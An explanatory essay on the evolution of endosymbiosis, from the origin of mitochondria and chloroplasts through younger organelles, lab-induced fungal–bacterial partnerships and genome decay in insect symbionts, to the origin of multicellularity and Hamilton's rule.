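Oborník distinguishes the benefit that starts a partnership from the function that makes it permanent. A host and its symbiont begin with many of the same abilities, such as making a particular vitamin. Only one partner needs to keep each ability, so either can lose it. If the host happens to lose it, the symbiont becomes essential for a reason unrelated to why the partnership began.

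Many mitochondria no longer respire. Some eukaryotes in oxygen-free places have hydrogenosomes, which descend from the same bacterium, produce hydrogen and make ATP without oxygen. Others have mitosomes, small remnants that make no ATP and have no DNA. Mitosomes survive mainly because they help make iron-sulphur clusters.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the guts of animals, has no mitochondria, not even a remnant. It belongs to the oxymonads, a group whose ancestors did have them. These ancestors acquired bacterial genes for building iron-sulphur clusters in a different way, in the main fluid of the cell. They already lived without oxygen and got their ATP by breaking down food in that same fluid. Once the new genes supplied the clusters, the cell no longer needed its mitochondria and could lose them. That line of mitochondria died out after well over a billion years inside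 host cells, and the host survived.

### What the partners first gained

In 1967, Lynn Margulis revived the old idea that mitochondria had once been bacteria and tied it to the rise of oxygen. In her account, a host that could not use oxygen took in a bacterium that could. The host gave the bacterium food and shelter, and the bacterium let the host live in surroundings that now contained oxygen.

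In a later version, the bacterium first protected the host by using up oxygen inside it before the oxygen could do damage, and supplied ATP only later. Oborník reports a serious objection: electron transport in mitochondria is itself a source of the reactive forms of oxygen that harm cells. But he also gives a reason to keep oxygen in the explanation, since no known eukaryote can live permanently in oxygen without mitochondria that respire.

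William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed a very different account of how the partnership began in 1998. Müller had helped to discover hydrogenosomes, which make hydrogen and by then clearly shared an ancestor with mitochondria. They are hard to explain if the original bacterium supplied only respiration. In Martin and Müller's hydrogen hypothesis, the bacterium respired when oxygen was present and otherwise fermented, giving off hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The host was an archaeon that lived on those two gases and made methane. Once the host moved away from geological sources of hydrogen, it depended on the bacterium and gradually enclosed it, capturing more of the gas. Respiration became useful to the host only when the combined cell moved into water with oxygen.

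The hypothesis required an archaeal host long before anyone had found the Asgard archaea, which counts strongly in its favour. Its details have less support. *Inference and reconstruction of the heimdallarchaeial ancestry of eukaryotes* infers that the last common ancestor of eukaryotes and their closest archaeal relatives lived by fermenting organic matter. Fermenters tend to give off hydrogen, as the cultured Asgard archaeon does, so some newer models keep the hydrogen exchange but reverse its direction, with the bacterium consuming the host's hydrogen.

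All of these hydrogen models allow the partnership to begin without oxygen, and so does the argument for separating the origin of mitochondria from the rise of oxygen. Appler and colleagues complicated this view in 2026, when they published 404 new Asgard genomes recovered from DNA in marine sediments. In the two groups they examined most closely, one of them the Hodarchaeales, 71% of the genomes had genes for complex IV, the enzyme that transfers electrons to oxygen at the end of respiration. Many of these archaea live in coastal sediments where oxygen comes and goes. The researchers conclude that both hydrogen production and aerobic respiration "may have been present" in the ancestor these archaea share with eukaryotes, according to the abstract reproduced in UT Austin's *New study published in Nature on an expansion of genomic catalog*.

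This makes it easier to see how the partners met, but it doesn't show that oxygen brought them together. Appler and colleagues warn that a trait of some modern organisms need not be ancestral, and they think these archaea got their complex IV genes from bacteria. Only 54 of the 869 Asgard genomes they studied looked like those of oxygen users. The finding also creates a problem for Margulis's account, because a host that could already respire had less to gain from a partner that could too. To explain the merger, Appler and colleagues suggest that the bacterium added membrane for respiration, which left the host's outer membrane free for other work, such as engulfing food.

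UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life* goes further and favours an "oxygen-rich environment". It cites a jump to roughly modern oxygen levels about 1.7 billion years ago, but both the date and the amount conflict with the geological evidence. The partners also didn't need much oxygen. *E. coli* can grow by respiration at about 0.001 per cent of today's oxygen level. A bacterium that could respire and an archaeon that released hydrogen could have lived together in mud with only traces of oxygen, so the finding is compatible with both an exchange of hydrogen and a benefit from oxygen.

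### Whether the host was already complex

If the host had internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus before the merger, mitochondria did not start the rise in cells' complexity, though they may have contributed to it.

Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used duplicated genes to investigate the order of events. After a gene duplicates, its two copies gradually diverge, so the difference between them shows roughly how old the duplication is. They dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal and 40 of bacterial origin. All the duplications predate the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes.

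| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Host lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Mitochondrial lineage splits from its closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| Merger under way | by about 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

Kay and colleagues date the merger indirectly, because no branching point in a family tree corresponds to one cell moving into another. They infer that the mitochondrial lineage was probably already inside a host when its genes began to show many duplications, since genes duplicate much more often in eukaryotes than in bacteria. Some of the first genes to duplicate now work in the nucleus. Others belong to the protein import system, whose dated duplications fall between 2.24 and 1.94 billion years ago.

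About 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes came before the merger. The genes duplicated by then include some for branched actin filaments and for moving material between internal compartments, so Kay and colleagues conclude that the host was already fairly complex. But a gene could have duplicated 2.7 billion years ago and taken on its modern function much later, so the duplication gives only the earliest possible date for that function. Kay and colleagues don't claim that the host was as large or elaborate as a modern eukaryotic cell, and the Asgard archaea that microbiologists have grown so far are about as small and simple as other microbes.

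An earlier study of duplications, *Gene duplications trace mitochondria to the onset of eukaryote complexity*, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared genes from 5,655 bacterial and archaeal genomes with those of 150 eukaryotes, and inferred that a resident symbiont was copying genes into its host's chromosomes before complexity arose. The biologist Sebé Pedrós notes that more recent studies by Kay, Tobiasson and Bernabeu and their colleagues largely agree that the mitochondrion arrived late, although they disagree about how much other bacteria contributed. All three teams rely on gene trees, so they could share some errors. A host with some complexity now seems more likely than a plain archaeon, but nobody has found such a cell, living or fossilized.

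The new dates also weaken one argument against a link between the merger and oxygen. Earlier estimates put the first cells with mitochondria well after the Great Oxidation Event, and Kay and colleagues' date for the last common ancestor is consistent with that. But they put the merger itself near the end of that event, which they date to 2.43–2.22 billion years ago. This timing doesn't establish a link, because the dates are uncertain by a hundred million years or more and most of the ocean still lacked oxygen.

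### The dispute over energy

Nick Lane, a biochemist, and William Martin argued in 2010 that only mitochondria could have supplied enough energy for complex cells to evolve. Bacteria make most of their ATP at the membrane around the cell. If a round cell doubles in width, its surface area becomes four times as large and its volume eight times as large, so each unit of volume has half as much membrane. A very large bacterium also seems to need copies of its genome near the membrane to control respiration there. Mitochondria remove both limits because they supply membrane inside the cell and carry only the few genes needed there.

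*Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* illustrates the saving by giving a giant bacterium and an amoeba equal amounts of DNA, 100,000 million base pairs each, and the same 26,000 control copies. The bacterium's copies are whole genomes of 3.8 million base pairs. Together they take up

26,000 × 3.8 million = 98,800 million base pairs,

or almost 99% of the total. The amoeba's copies are mitochondrial genomes of 30,000 base pairs, and they take up 780 million, less than 1%. The rest is free to evolve. In principle, this could allow genomes to expand more than 200,000-fold. In practice, eukaryotes have on average about 500 times as much DNA as bacteria and archaea but only four times as many genes, so they have used little of that room for genes. The evidence behind the idea was also thin. As *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* notes,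 Lane and Martin had data on 12 eukaryotes and 55 bacteria and archaea.

Lynch and Marinov (2017) rejected the argument in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. They concluded that eukaryotes use energy no more efficiently than bacteria do, and found no reason to think mitochondrial membranes directly caused the rise of complex cells. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* then questioned the figures Lynch and Marinov had collected for cell sizes and numbers of molecules. They replied in *Response to Martin and colleagues* (2018) that their conclusions still held.

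The dispute has since turned to how much ATP a cell needs to make an amino acid, the building block of proteins. According to Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, Lynch and Marinov put the average for *E. coli* at 23.5 ATP, while the true average is 0.28. The figures differ about 84-fold because the two sides count differently. Martin counts the ATP that a cell uses to make the amino acid from glucose. Lynch and Marinov also count the ATP that the cell could have gained by burning the ingredients instead. Martin objects that a growing cell doesn't have that option, because it can't build proteins from ingredients it has burned.

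Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, compares Lynch's totals with laboratory measurements. He calculates that, by those totals, an *E. coli* cell would need 44 billion ATP for each division, but it makes only about 10.5 billion. To make 44 billion, the cell would have to get about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, and the maximum is about 30.

Martin is right that these costs can't describe ATP actually used. But in a passage that Martin quotes, Lynch uses them to estimate how much a new feature slows growth, by dividing the feature's cost by the cost of the whole cell. If both figures include forgone energy, some of the overestimate cancels out. Martin accepts that the method can suit a small extra burden, such as a few added genes. His criticism therefore weakens Lynch and Marinov's totals more than some of their comparisons, and it doesn't show that mitochondria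 gave early eukaryotes more energy.

For that, Martin offers a separate calculation, in which the first symbionts could have doubled the host's supply of ATP. This requires that the host had received genes from the symbiont that let it grow on amino acids from its surroundings, and that it had previously built its own organic matter from carbon dioxide through the acetyl-CoA pathway. The second condition is doubtful because, according to the same reconstruction in which the host's ancestor was a fermenter, its lineage had already lost this pathway.

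Some cells have lost their mitochondria and stayed complex. *Breath-giving cooperation* points out that some of these cells have barely more genes than large bacteria, which suggests that a cell can engulf prey without mitochondrial energy. But they inherited that ability from ancestors with mitochondria, so it remains unclear whether a cell could have become complex without mitochondria.

### Cooperation, capture or infection

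If the merger began with an exchange of hydrogen, it looks like cooperation, since both partners gained from the start. In the capture account, the host ate or enclosed the bacterium and then lived off it. Oborník compares organelles of this kind to milked cows and says the host slowly digests them by taking their products. On that view, the host first kept the bacterium much as a farmer keeps livestock, and the relationship became absorption when the bacterium lost the genes it needed to live alone.

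The relationship may also have begun as an infection. Oborník describes a proposal that the bacterium was an energy parasite that used a membrane protein to take in the host's ATP. Some living alphaproteobacteria do this, including *Rickettsia*, which causes typhus. The host would have gained nothing at first, and dependence could have grown out of its defences against a parasite it could not remove. But the comparison with *Rickettsia* has weakened. Kay and colleagues' tree places the mitochondrial lineage beside the main group of alphaproteobacteria rather than inside it with *Rickettsia*, and the carrier that lets ATP out of mitochondria is unrelated to the protein that brings it into *Rickettsia*.

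The dates don't settle the matter either. Kay and colleagues found that the host's digestive compartments developed at about the same time as the merger, but they couldn't tell which came first. If the host could not yet swallow other cells, it could not have captured the bacterium as food. The relationship may well have changed over time, because hosts passing the bacteria to their offspring would have favoured bacteria that did the host less harm.

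### The conflict that remains

The interests of mitochondria and their hosts still don't match completely. A cell contains many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and a variant that copies itself faster can take over even if it harms the cell. In baker's yeast, some mutant mitochondrial genomes have lost the genes for respiration and still crowd out the normal type, much as the mutant particles in Lewontin's mould do.

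In most animals and plants, offspring get their mitochondria only from the mother. The usual explanation is that this limits such competition. If both parents contributed, every fertilised egg would contain two unrelated strains, and selection would favour whichever multiplied faster. When only the mother contributes, the mitochondria in a body are nearly identical, so they gain little by competing, and a harmful variant can't spread into families that don't already carry it.

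This arrangement creates a different conflict, however, because males usually don't pass on their mitochondria. The clearest result is male sterility in plants. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but usually only the seeds carry mitochondria to the next generation. Suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops a plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to make 10% more seeds. The mitochondrial gene now leaves 10% more copies. A nuclear gene leaves far fewer, because it normally passes on half of its copies through pollen, and the plant would have to make about twice as many seeds to make up for the loss. Natural selection has repeatedly favoured nuclear genes, called restorers, that block the mitochondrial gene and bring back the pollen. Plant breeders use these mitochondrial mutations to produce hybrid seed, because a plant without pollen can't fertilise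 itself.

### The fate of those who merged and those who did not

This case fits the general question only in part. The new kind of agent was the composite cell, which became dominant among large organisms only much later. As far as anyone can tell, neither partner was a new and dominant kind of agent when they met, and neither group, archaea or bacteria, went on to absorb or take over the other. Both partners lost their independence. The host's descendants kept most of the genes and most of the control, but nearly all of them would die without mitochondria.

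Martin cites an estimate that about 10⁴⁰ bacteria and archaea have ever lived, and says that only one of them became the mitochondrion and only one became its host. Free-living relatives of both survived and still live side by side. Appler and colleagues searched public databases and found alphaproteobacteria, the mitochondrion's relatives, in 824 of 829 samples that contained Hodarchaeales, the host's relatives.

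The host's closer relatives did much worse, leaving no known living descendants. If Kay and colleagues are right, the host's lineage spent more than half a billion years becoming more complex before the merger, and it probably produced many side branches along the way. Every known eukaryote either has mitochondria or comes from ancestors that did, so the complex cells that never acquired them seem to have died out. The composite may have outcompeted or eaten them, or the cause may have been unrelated. Nobody can yet say which, because there are no fossils that can be assigned to them and no genomes to compare.

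## Chloroplasts and insect symbionts: what happens to partners after absorption

The mitochondrion is a single, very old case. Bacteria have moved into other organisms many times since, and some of these later partnerships are recent enough to study while they are still changing. In a few, the bacterium has become an organelle, a specialised part of the cell, as the mitochondrion did. Far more often it has stayed a symbiont, and many of these symbionts have decayed inside their hosts.

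### The chloroplast

Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, descend from a cyanobacterium that entered a cell that already had mitochondria. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* dates this event to between 1.6 and 2.1 billion years ago. A chloroplast genome codes for at most 240 proteins, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024). The host makes the other proteins the chloroplast needs, and the chloroplast imports them much as a mitochondrion does.

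Mitochondria and chloroplasts could not have inherited their protein-import machinery complete from bacteria. Bacteria have several systems for moving proteins outward, but these can't simply run in reverse, and bacteria generally lack any system for taking in a host's proteins. The import channels in both organelles combine bacterial parts with new ones. Sørensen and colleagues think the difficulty of evolving such channels is probably a main reason so few symbionts have become organelles.

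Some descendants of the cells that absorbed a cyanobacterium were later absorbed themselves. Other eukaryotes engulfed red and green algae and kept them. *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* lists diatoms and dinoflagellates among the lineages that resulted. In a few of these lineages, a shrunken remnant of the alga's nucleus remains beside the chloroplast. The malaria parasite also descends from a merger of this kind. Its chloroplast no longer photosynthesises but still makes a few compounds that the parasite depends on.

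### Two younger organelles

*Paulinella chromatophora* is an amoeba that lives by photosynthesis. Its ancestor took in a different cyanobacterium from the one that became the chloroplast, 90 to 140 million years ago, in the only other known event of this kind. That bacterium's descendant, the chromatophore, has about 1 million base pairs and roughly 870 protein-coding genes. Its closest free-living relative with a sequenced genome has about 3 million base pairs and 3,346 protein-coding genes, according to *Natural selection drove metabolic specialization of the chromatophore in Paulinella chromatophora*.

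The amoeba *Paulinella* sends hundreds of proteins into the chromatophore, some of which replace proteins whose genes the chromatophore has lost. Most are encoded by the amoeba's own genes, and the others by genes it picked up from unrelated bacteria. The proteins seem to travel through the compartments that cells normally use for secretion, unlike proteins entering chloroplasts. Some of the imported proteins help copy DNA, so the host probably controls when the chromatophore replicates its genome. Since *Paulinella* evolved this system separately, protein import can't be unique to one ancient merger.

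The newest candidate is UCYN-A, a cyanobacterium that lives inside a single-celled alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. The marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found a short piece of its DNA in Pacific seawater in 1998, when the bacterium was still unknown, according to the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray laboratory in Berkeley. UCYN-A turns nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the alga can use. It has lost the genes for making sugar from carbon dioxide, and the alga makes sugar for it.

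In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Coale, Loconte and colleagues argued that UCYN-A has become an organelle, which they named the nitroplast. Their X-ray images showed that it divides in step with the alga's other organelles, so each daughter cell gets one. When they compared isolated UCYN-A with the whole alga, they found that more than 350 proteins encoded by the alga were more abundant in UCYN-A. These include enzymes for metabolic steps that UCYN-A no longer has the genes for (American Society for Microbiology, *Beyond Endosymbiosis*). About 62% of the enriched proteins had a similar extra stretch at one end, which probably directs them to UCYN-A.

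This is good evidence of import, although nobody has yet found the channel. *Living together*, a 2026 review, accepts the nitroplast as the fourth organelle known to have come from a bacterium. However, the alga can lose its nitroplast and survive in culture when researchers supply nitrogen compounds. This doesn't disqualify the nitroplast as an organelle, since some eukaryotes have lost their mitochondria too, but the alga still depends less on the nitroplast than the nitroplast does on the alga. Sørensen and colleagues also report no sign that genes have moved from the nitroplast to the alga's nucleus, so gene transfer, which was prominent in the history of the mitochondrion, may not be necessary for a symbiont to become an organelle.

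Protein import may not be necessary either. Diatoms of the genus *Epithemia* contain diazoplasts, close relatives of UCYN-A that also fix nitrogen and have been inside their hosts for 12 to 35 million years. Diazoplasts can't live alone, and the diatom passes them to its offspring even when it reproduces sexually. Yet a search of their proteins found only six that came from the host. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) uses diazoplasts to question whether two cells need gene transfer and protein import to integrate stably.

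### Starting a partnership in the laboratory

Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, created a new partnership to watch its first generations. Some strains of the mould *Rhizopus microsporus* house the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and can't form spores without it, but the researchers picked a strain that has no bacteria and resists infection. They softened the walls of young fungal threads with enzymes, pierced them with a hollow probe whose opening was at most a thousandth of a millimetre across, and injected 1 to 30 bacteria.

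*E. coli* injected into the fungus multiplied fast and formed clumps. The fungus built walls across its threads to seal off the clumps, and no *E. coli* reached the spores. *M. rhizoxinica* spread through the threads without setting off this defence and got into a small share of the spores. But it was a burden to them, and only 6.3% of the spores that carried it germinated, compared with 63% of those without it.

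The bacteria also carried a fluorescent protein, so a sorting machine could pick out the spores that contained them. The researchers grew only those spores and repeated the cycle for ten rounds. By the end, 75% of the spores with bacteria germinated, about the same as those without. The share of spores that contained bacteria rose from 0.01% to as much as 24%.

Only the fungus adapted. Giger and colleagues found new mutations in its genome but none in the bacterium's. When they injected the original bacterium into the evolved fungus, 88% of the resulting spores germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair. The evolved spores held fewer bacteria, which seems to partly explain the higher germination rate.

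The sorting machine served as a scaffold, an outside condition that makes separate agents reproduce together before they have evolved to do so. When the researchers stopped sorting, the original pair all but disappeared within one round and the evolved pair within four or five. In nature, a benefit to the fungus would have to take the place of sorting. The bacterium may have offered one, because in its new host it made a toxin that protects other strains of the mould from amoebae and worms, but the experiment didn't expose the fungus to either.

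In a follow-up study, *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025) injected the fungus with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a bacterium that normally lives free in soil and water. At first it behaved like an infection, doubling every 1.7 hours inside the fungus. In the first round of sorting, 3% to 11% of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 52% of spores from the untouched strain. The researchers took one of their three injected lines through 20 rounds. Germination improved, the surviving spores tolerated about twice as many bacteria, and the fungus turned down many of the defence genes it had switched on earlier.

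Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, in which one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. Their figures suggest that the fungus was still harmed considerably. After 20 rounds, it took 112 minutes to double its mass, compared with 98 minutes for the untouched strain. When they stored spores from round 20 without food for 28 days, only 1 of the 288 with bacteria germinated, compared with 93 of the 288 without. The fungus had adapted to tolerate the bacteria, but only selection by the sorting machine favored keeping them.

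### Who profits when a host houses algae

A long-lasting partnership need not benefit both sides. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond predator, houses green algae of the genus *Chlorella* and gives them nitrogen compounds in return for sugar and oxygen. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) tested whether both partners benefit from this exchange. They grew the partners together and apart, varying the light and the supply of bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, within ranges found in nature.

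In bright light with little food, hosts with algae grew five times as fast as hosts without, but in the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they divided. Algae living alone became more numerous as the light increased, while algae inside hosts were least numerous in the brightest light, where the hosts gained most. A host needs fewer algae when each one produces more sugar, so this pattern is consistent with hosts limiting their algae for their own benefit. The algae inside hosts also used light less efficiently, as algae short of nitrogen do. Lowe and colleagues found no conditions in which both partners benefited, and concluded that the host exploits the algae.

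The test may overstate how well algae do outside the host, because algae in a flask don't face the many predators found in a pond. Lowe and colleagues accept that protection from predators or parasites could change the balance. The test also compares total numbers of algae, and the number inside hosts is limited by the room available there. The evidence that the host controls the algae is therefore stronger than the evidence that wild algae would be better off alone.

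Newer work supports the finding that the host controls its symbionts. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* (2025) reports that *Paramecium* constantly digests some of its algae, even when it has other food and the algae have light, and digests more of them when it is starving or in the dark. This is close to keeping livestock. In a related pair, the algae may exploit the host instead. *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis* (2025) reports that algae inside the host *Tetrahymena utriculariae* had less chlorophyll than free-living ones, and suggests that they live partly off the host, though nobody has measured the flow of nutrients directly.

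What happens to a symbiont depends largely on whether it can multiply inside its host. An alga has to multiply to avoid ending up as food, but it is a parasite if it multiplies unchecked. Anthony, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise evolution of composite phenotypes underlies the emergence of photo-endosymbiosis*, offered six related species of algae to sea anemones and young corals. Only three species multiplied inside both hosts, and a strain's original habitat poorly predicted which ones would.

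A fairer partnership can also start as exploitation. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) argues that this route is easier than starting with mutual benefit, because the host can impose the arrangement and benefits to the other side can evolve later. But the exploiter risks becoming dependent on the partnership. Minter, Lowe and colleagues found that *Paramecium*, the host, is more likely than its algae to evolve this dependence. The algae can still live alone, and Lowe and colleagues expect conflict with the host to favour algae that keep this ability.

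### Why genomes decay inside a host

Many insect symbionts have lost that ability. Aphids feed on plant sap, which is rich in sugar but poor in several amino acids that animals can't make. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* makes these amino acids for them and gets sugar in return. It has lived in special cells of the aphid and passed from mother to offspring for more than 100 million years. In the pea aphid, its genome has shrunk to 640,000 base pairs, about a seventh the size of the genome of its relative *E. coli*.

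Relaxed selection is part of the cause. A bacterium in a stable environment with plenty of food doesn't need genes for finding food or surviving drought, so mutations can disable those genes and later deletions gradually remove them.

Symbionts also lose genes that they could still use, because their populations are small. Each mother passes only a limited number of bacteria to each offspring, so luck has a large say in which variants get through. Selection can reliably remove a harmful mutation only if

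*s* ≫ 1/*N*,

where *s* is the fraction by which the mutation lowers reproduction and *N* is the size of the breeding population. Suppose a mutation lowers reproduction by 0.01%. In a population of a million bacteria, it has practically no chance of taking over. In a population of a thousand, its chance is about 90% of that of a mutation with no effect at all.

Free-living bacteria can repair some of this damage by picking up working genes from their neighbours. Symbionts sealed inside an insect rarely have such neighbours, and many have lost the genes for recombination. If every surviving line carries a harmful mutation, the lines can't combine their undamaged parts to recover a sound genome. Biologists call this one-way build-up of harmful mutations Muller's ratchet. *Extended genomes* reports that mutations have made *Buchnera*'s proteins so sensitive to heat that they may limit where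 aphids can live.

When a host compensates for its symbiont's decay, the symbiont can lose even more genes, as the ancestor of mitochondria did. *Nardonella*, a symbiont of weevils, has about 200 genes for proteins and seems to still supply only one useful product, the amino acid tyrosine, which weevils use to build their hard outer covering. It lacks the gene for the last step in making tyrosine, and the weevil provides the enzyme for that step.

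| Partner | Host | Genome (base pairs) | Time with host (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diazoplast | *Epithemia* diatoms | 2.5–3.0 million | 12–35 |
| Nitroplast | *Braarudosphaera* | 1.4 million | about 91 |
| Chromatophore | *Paulinella* | about 1 million | 90–140 |
| *Buchnera* | Pea aphid | 640,000 | more than 100 |
| *Nardonella* | Weevils | 200,000–230,000 | more than 100 |
| Chloroplast | Plants and algae | 100,000–200,000 | 1,600–2,100 |

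These genome sizes depend on the range of jobs each partner does as well as on time. *Nardonella*'s genome has shrunk almost to the size of a chloroplast's in perhaps a tenth of the time, while the chromatophore, which is about as old as *Nardonella*, still has four or five times as much DNA. The chromatophore needs many more genes for photosynthesis than *Nardonella* needs to make one amino acid.

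*Hodgkinia cicadicola*, which makes nutrients for cicadas, has gone further. The genome described in *Origin of an Alternative Genetic Code* has only about 144,000 base pairs. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has also split into several lineages that live in separate cells, each with only some of the original genes. National Geographic describes a periodical cicada with at least 17 different circles of *Hodgkinia* DNA, none of which has all the genes. The splitting has no obvious benefit for the cicada, which now needs all the fragments to get what one bacterium once provided and has to pass every one to its young. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* found that cicadas with more complex sets of *Hodgkinia* put up to six times as many *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg.

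### Trapped hosts and replaced partners

In 2015 the biologists Gordon Bennett and Nancy Moran called this kind of partnership an evolutionary rabbit hole, which *Extended genomes* describes as "a path more easily entered than extricated from". An insect that lives on sap can't drop the symbiont that makes its amino acids, even as the symbiont gets worse at making them. The insect can only compensate, and each compensation lets the symbiont decay further. If the symbiont fails completely and the host has no alternative, both die out.

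Some hosts have replaced their symbionts. Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, examined 24 species of Japanese cicada. Only nine still had *Hodgkinia*, while the other 15 had yeast-like fungi instead. The fungi's family tree showed that the switch had happened more than once, and that their closest relatives are parasites that kill cicadas. The team sequenced the genome of one of the fungi and found that it could probably make nearly all the amino acids and vitamins a cicada needs, more than *Hodgkinia* supplied.

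*Unity Makes Strength* reports that *Hodgkinia* had itself replaced an older bacterium, and that yeasts have replaced *Buchnera* in some aphids. *Sulcia*, *Hodgkinia*'s companion in cicadas, has lasted much better. The ancestors of cicadas and their relatives acquired it about 260 million years ago, and most of the group still has it. But Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues (2016), in *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae*, describe leafhoppers in which a fungus has replaced even *Sulcia*.

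A host may control a second partner more easily than its first. About 20 million years ago, cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium, whose genome is still about 4.5 million base pairs long. The weevils restrain the new bacterium with a small protein that stops bacterial cells from dividing normally. Antibodies against this protein also react with *Nardonella* taken from another weevil, so weevils were probably using it on *Nardonella* long before they replaced it.

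We can't tell from these cases how often a host escapes dying with its symbiont, because any cicada lineage that did die out left nothing to compare. The same bias affects any count of successful organelles.

Even so, the difference between chloroplasts and *Hodgkinia* needs explaining, because chloroplasts in most species also have few chances to exchange genes. Protein import may partly explain it. A plant can compensate for a failing chloroplast gene with a working copy in its nucleus, where sexual reproduction helps remove harmful mutations. Insects are known to deliver only a handful of proteins to their symbionts, although searches could have missed many. Researchers studying the pea aphid, for instance, detected only 1,940 of a predicted 34,616 proteins.

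If this is right, absorption preserved the chloroplast's ancestor partly because the host took over so much of its work. Its descendants live in every green leaf, with fewer than a tenth of the genes of a typical free-living cyanobacterium. *Nardonella* survives, supplying its host with one amino acid. In most of the Japanese cicadas, absorption only delayed the loss of *Hodgkinia*, while many bacteria that never entered an insect still live on their own.

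## How single cells became parts of bodies

Mitochondria and chloroplasts descend from bacteria that joined unrelated hosts. Bodies arose instead when close relatives joined, which is called a fraternal transition. *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* counts at least 25 separate origins of bodies, and Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, give more than 50. The count keeps rising as biologists draw more precise family trees. Most of these lineages have stayed fairly simple, and large, complex bodies evolved in only five groups: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae.

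### From a cluster to an individual

Cells can form a group either by staying attached after they divide, which produces a clone, or by coming together as separate cells, as in the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its cells live alone in the soil for many generations. When food runs out, they crawl together and build a stalk topped with spores, and the stalk cells die without reproducing.

Selection can act on clusters of cells as individuals only if the clusters reproduce and their offspring resemble them. A clump that grows and falls apart does neither reliably, but a scaffold in the environment can make up for this. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) uses the example of reeds in a pond. Bacteria form a mat around each reed, and the open water keeps the mats apart. When one mat dies, cells from a neighbouring mat can settle on the empty reed. Mats that last longer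 and shed more cells therefore leave more daughter mats, even though the bacteria have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

Most multicellular organisms pass through a single-cell stage, such as an egg or a spore, in every generation. Suppose a mutation makes one cell in a body multiply at its neighbours' expense. If the body reproduces by shedding lumps of tissue, a lump can contain both mutant and normal cells, and the mutant can go on spreading inside the offspring. If each offspring instead grows from one cell, it is either all mutant or all normal. The all-mutant offspring has no cooperative cells to exploit, so it does badly, and selection among bodies removes the mutation. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) mention in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* that cells with a shared starting point may also coordinate their development more easily,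 for instance when forming different cell types.

Larger groups can then divide labour, and the most drastic division is in reproduction. In National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again*, the biologist Richard Lenski explains that most of our cells belong to the soma, or body, and die with us. Only the germline, which makes eggs and sperm, can have descendants after that. A liver cell descends from cells that have been dividing for billions of years, but its line ends when the body dies.

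### Hamilton's rule in clones and mixed groups

By Hamilton's rule, help spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (*rB* > *C*). Suppose a cell gives up 10 descendants, and its work lets the rest of the group leave 15 more. In a clone, *r* is 1, and the helper's genes come out ahead:

1 × 15 − 10 = +5.

Now suppose that the group contains equal numbers of cells from four unrelated strains, and that everyone shares the benefit equally. Only a quarter of the extra descendants carry the helper's genes, so *r* is 0.25:

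0.25 × 15 − 10 = −6.25.

In the mixed group, the same help reduces the number of copies of the helper's genes that are passed on. To increase that number, the help would have to produce more than 40 extra descendants, compared with just over 10 in the clone. A cheat in the mixed group takes its share of the benefit and keeps its own 10 descendants, so it leaves more descendants than any helper.

Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lost the ability to build its spore-bearing stalk when researchers kept it at low relatedness. In a mixed group, a strain that avoids stalk duty gets more than its share of the spores, so it spreads until too few cells are left to build the stalk. High relatedness doesn't prevent such cheats from appearing, because mutation can produce them even in a group of identical cells, as Inglis, Ryu and colleagues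 point out in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles*.

Fisher and colleagues checked whether relatedness made a difference across the tree of life. They collected data on 168 species, sorted them by how their groups form, and identified which ones can't complete their life cycle as single cells. Such species, which include mammals but not *Dictyostelium*, are called obligately multicellular.

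| | Cells stay together (clonal) | Cells come together (possibly mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Species studied | 149 | 19 |
| Separate lineages | 12 | 5 |
| Lineages that became obligately multicellular | 9 | 0 |

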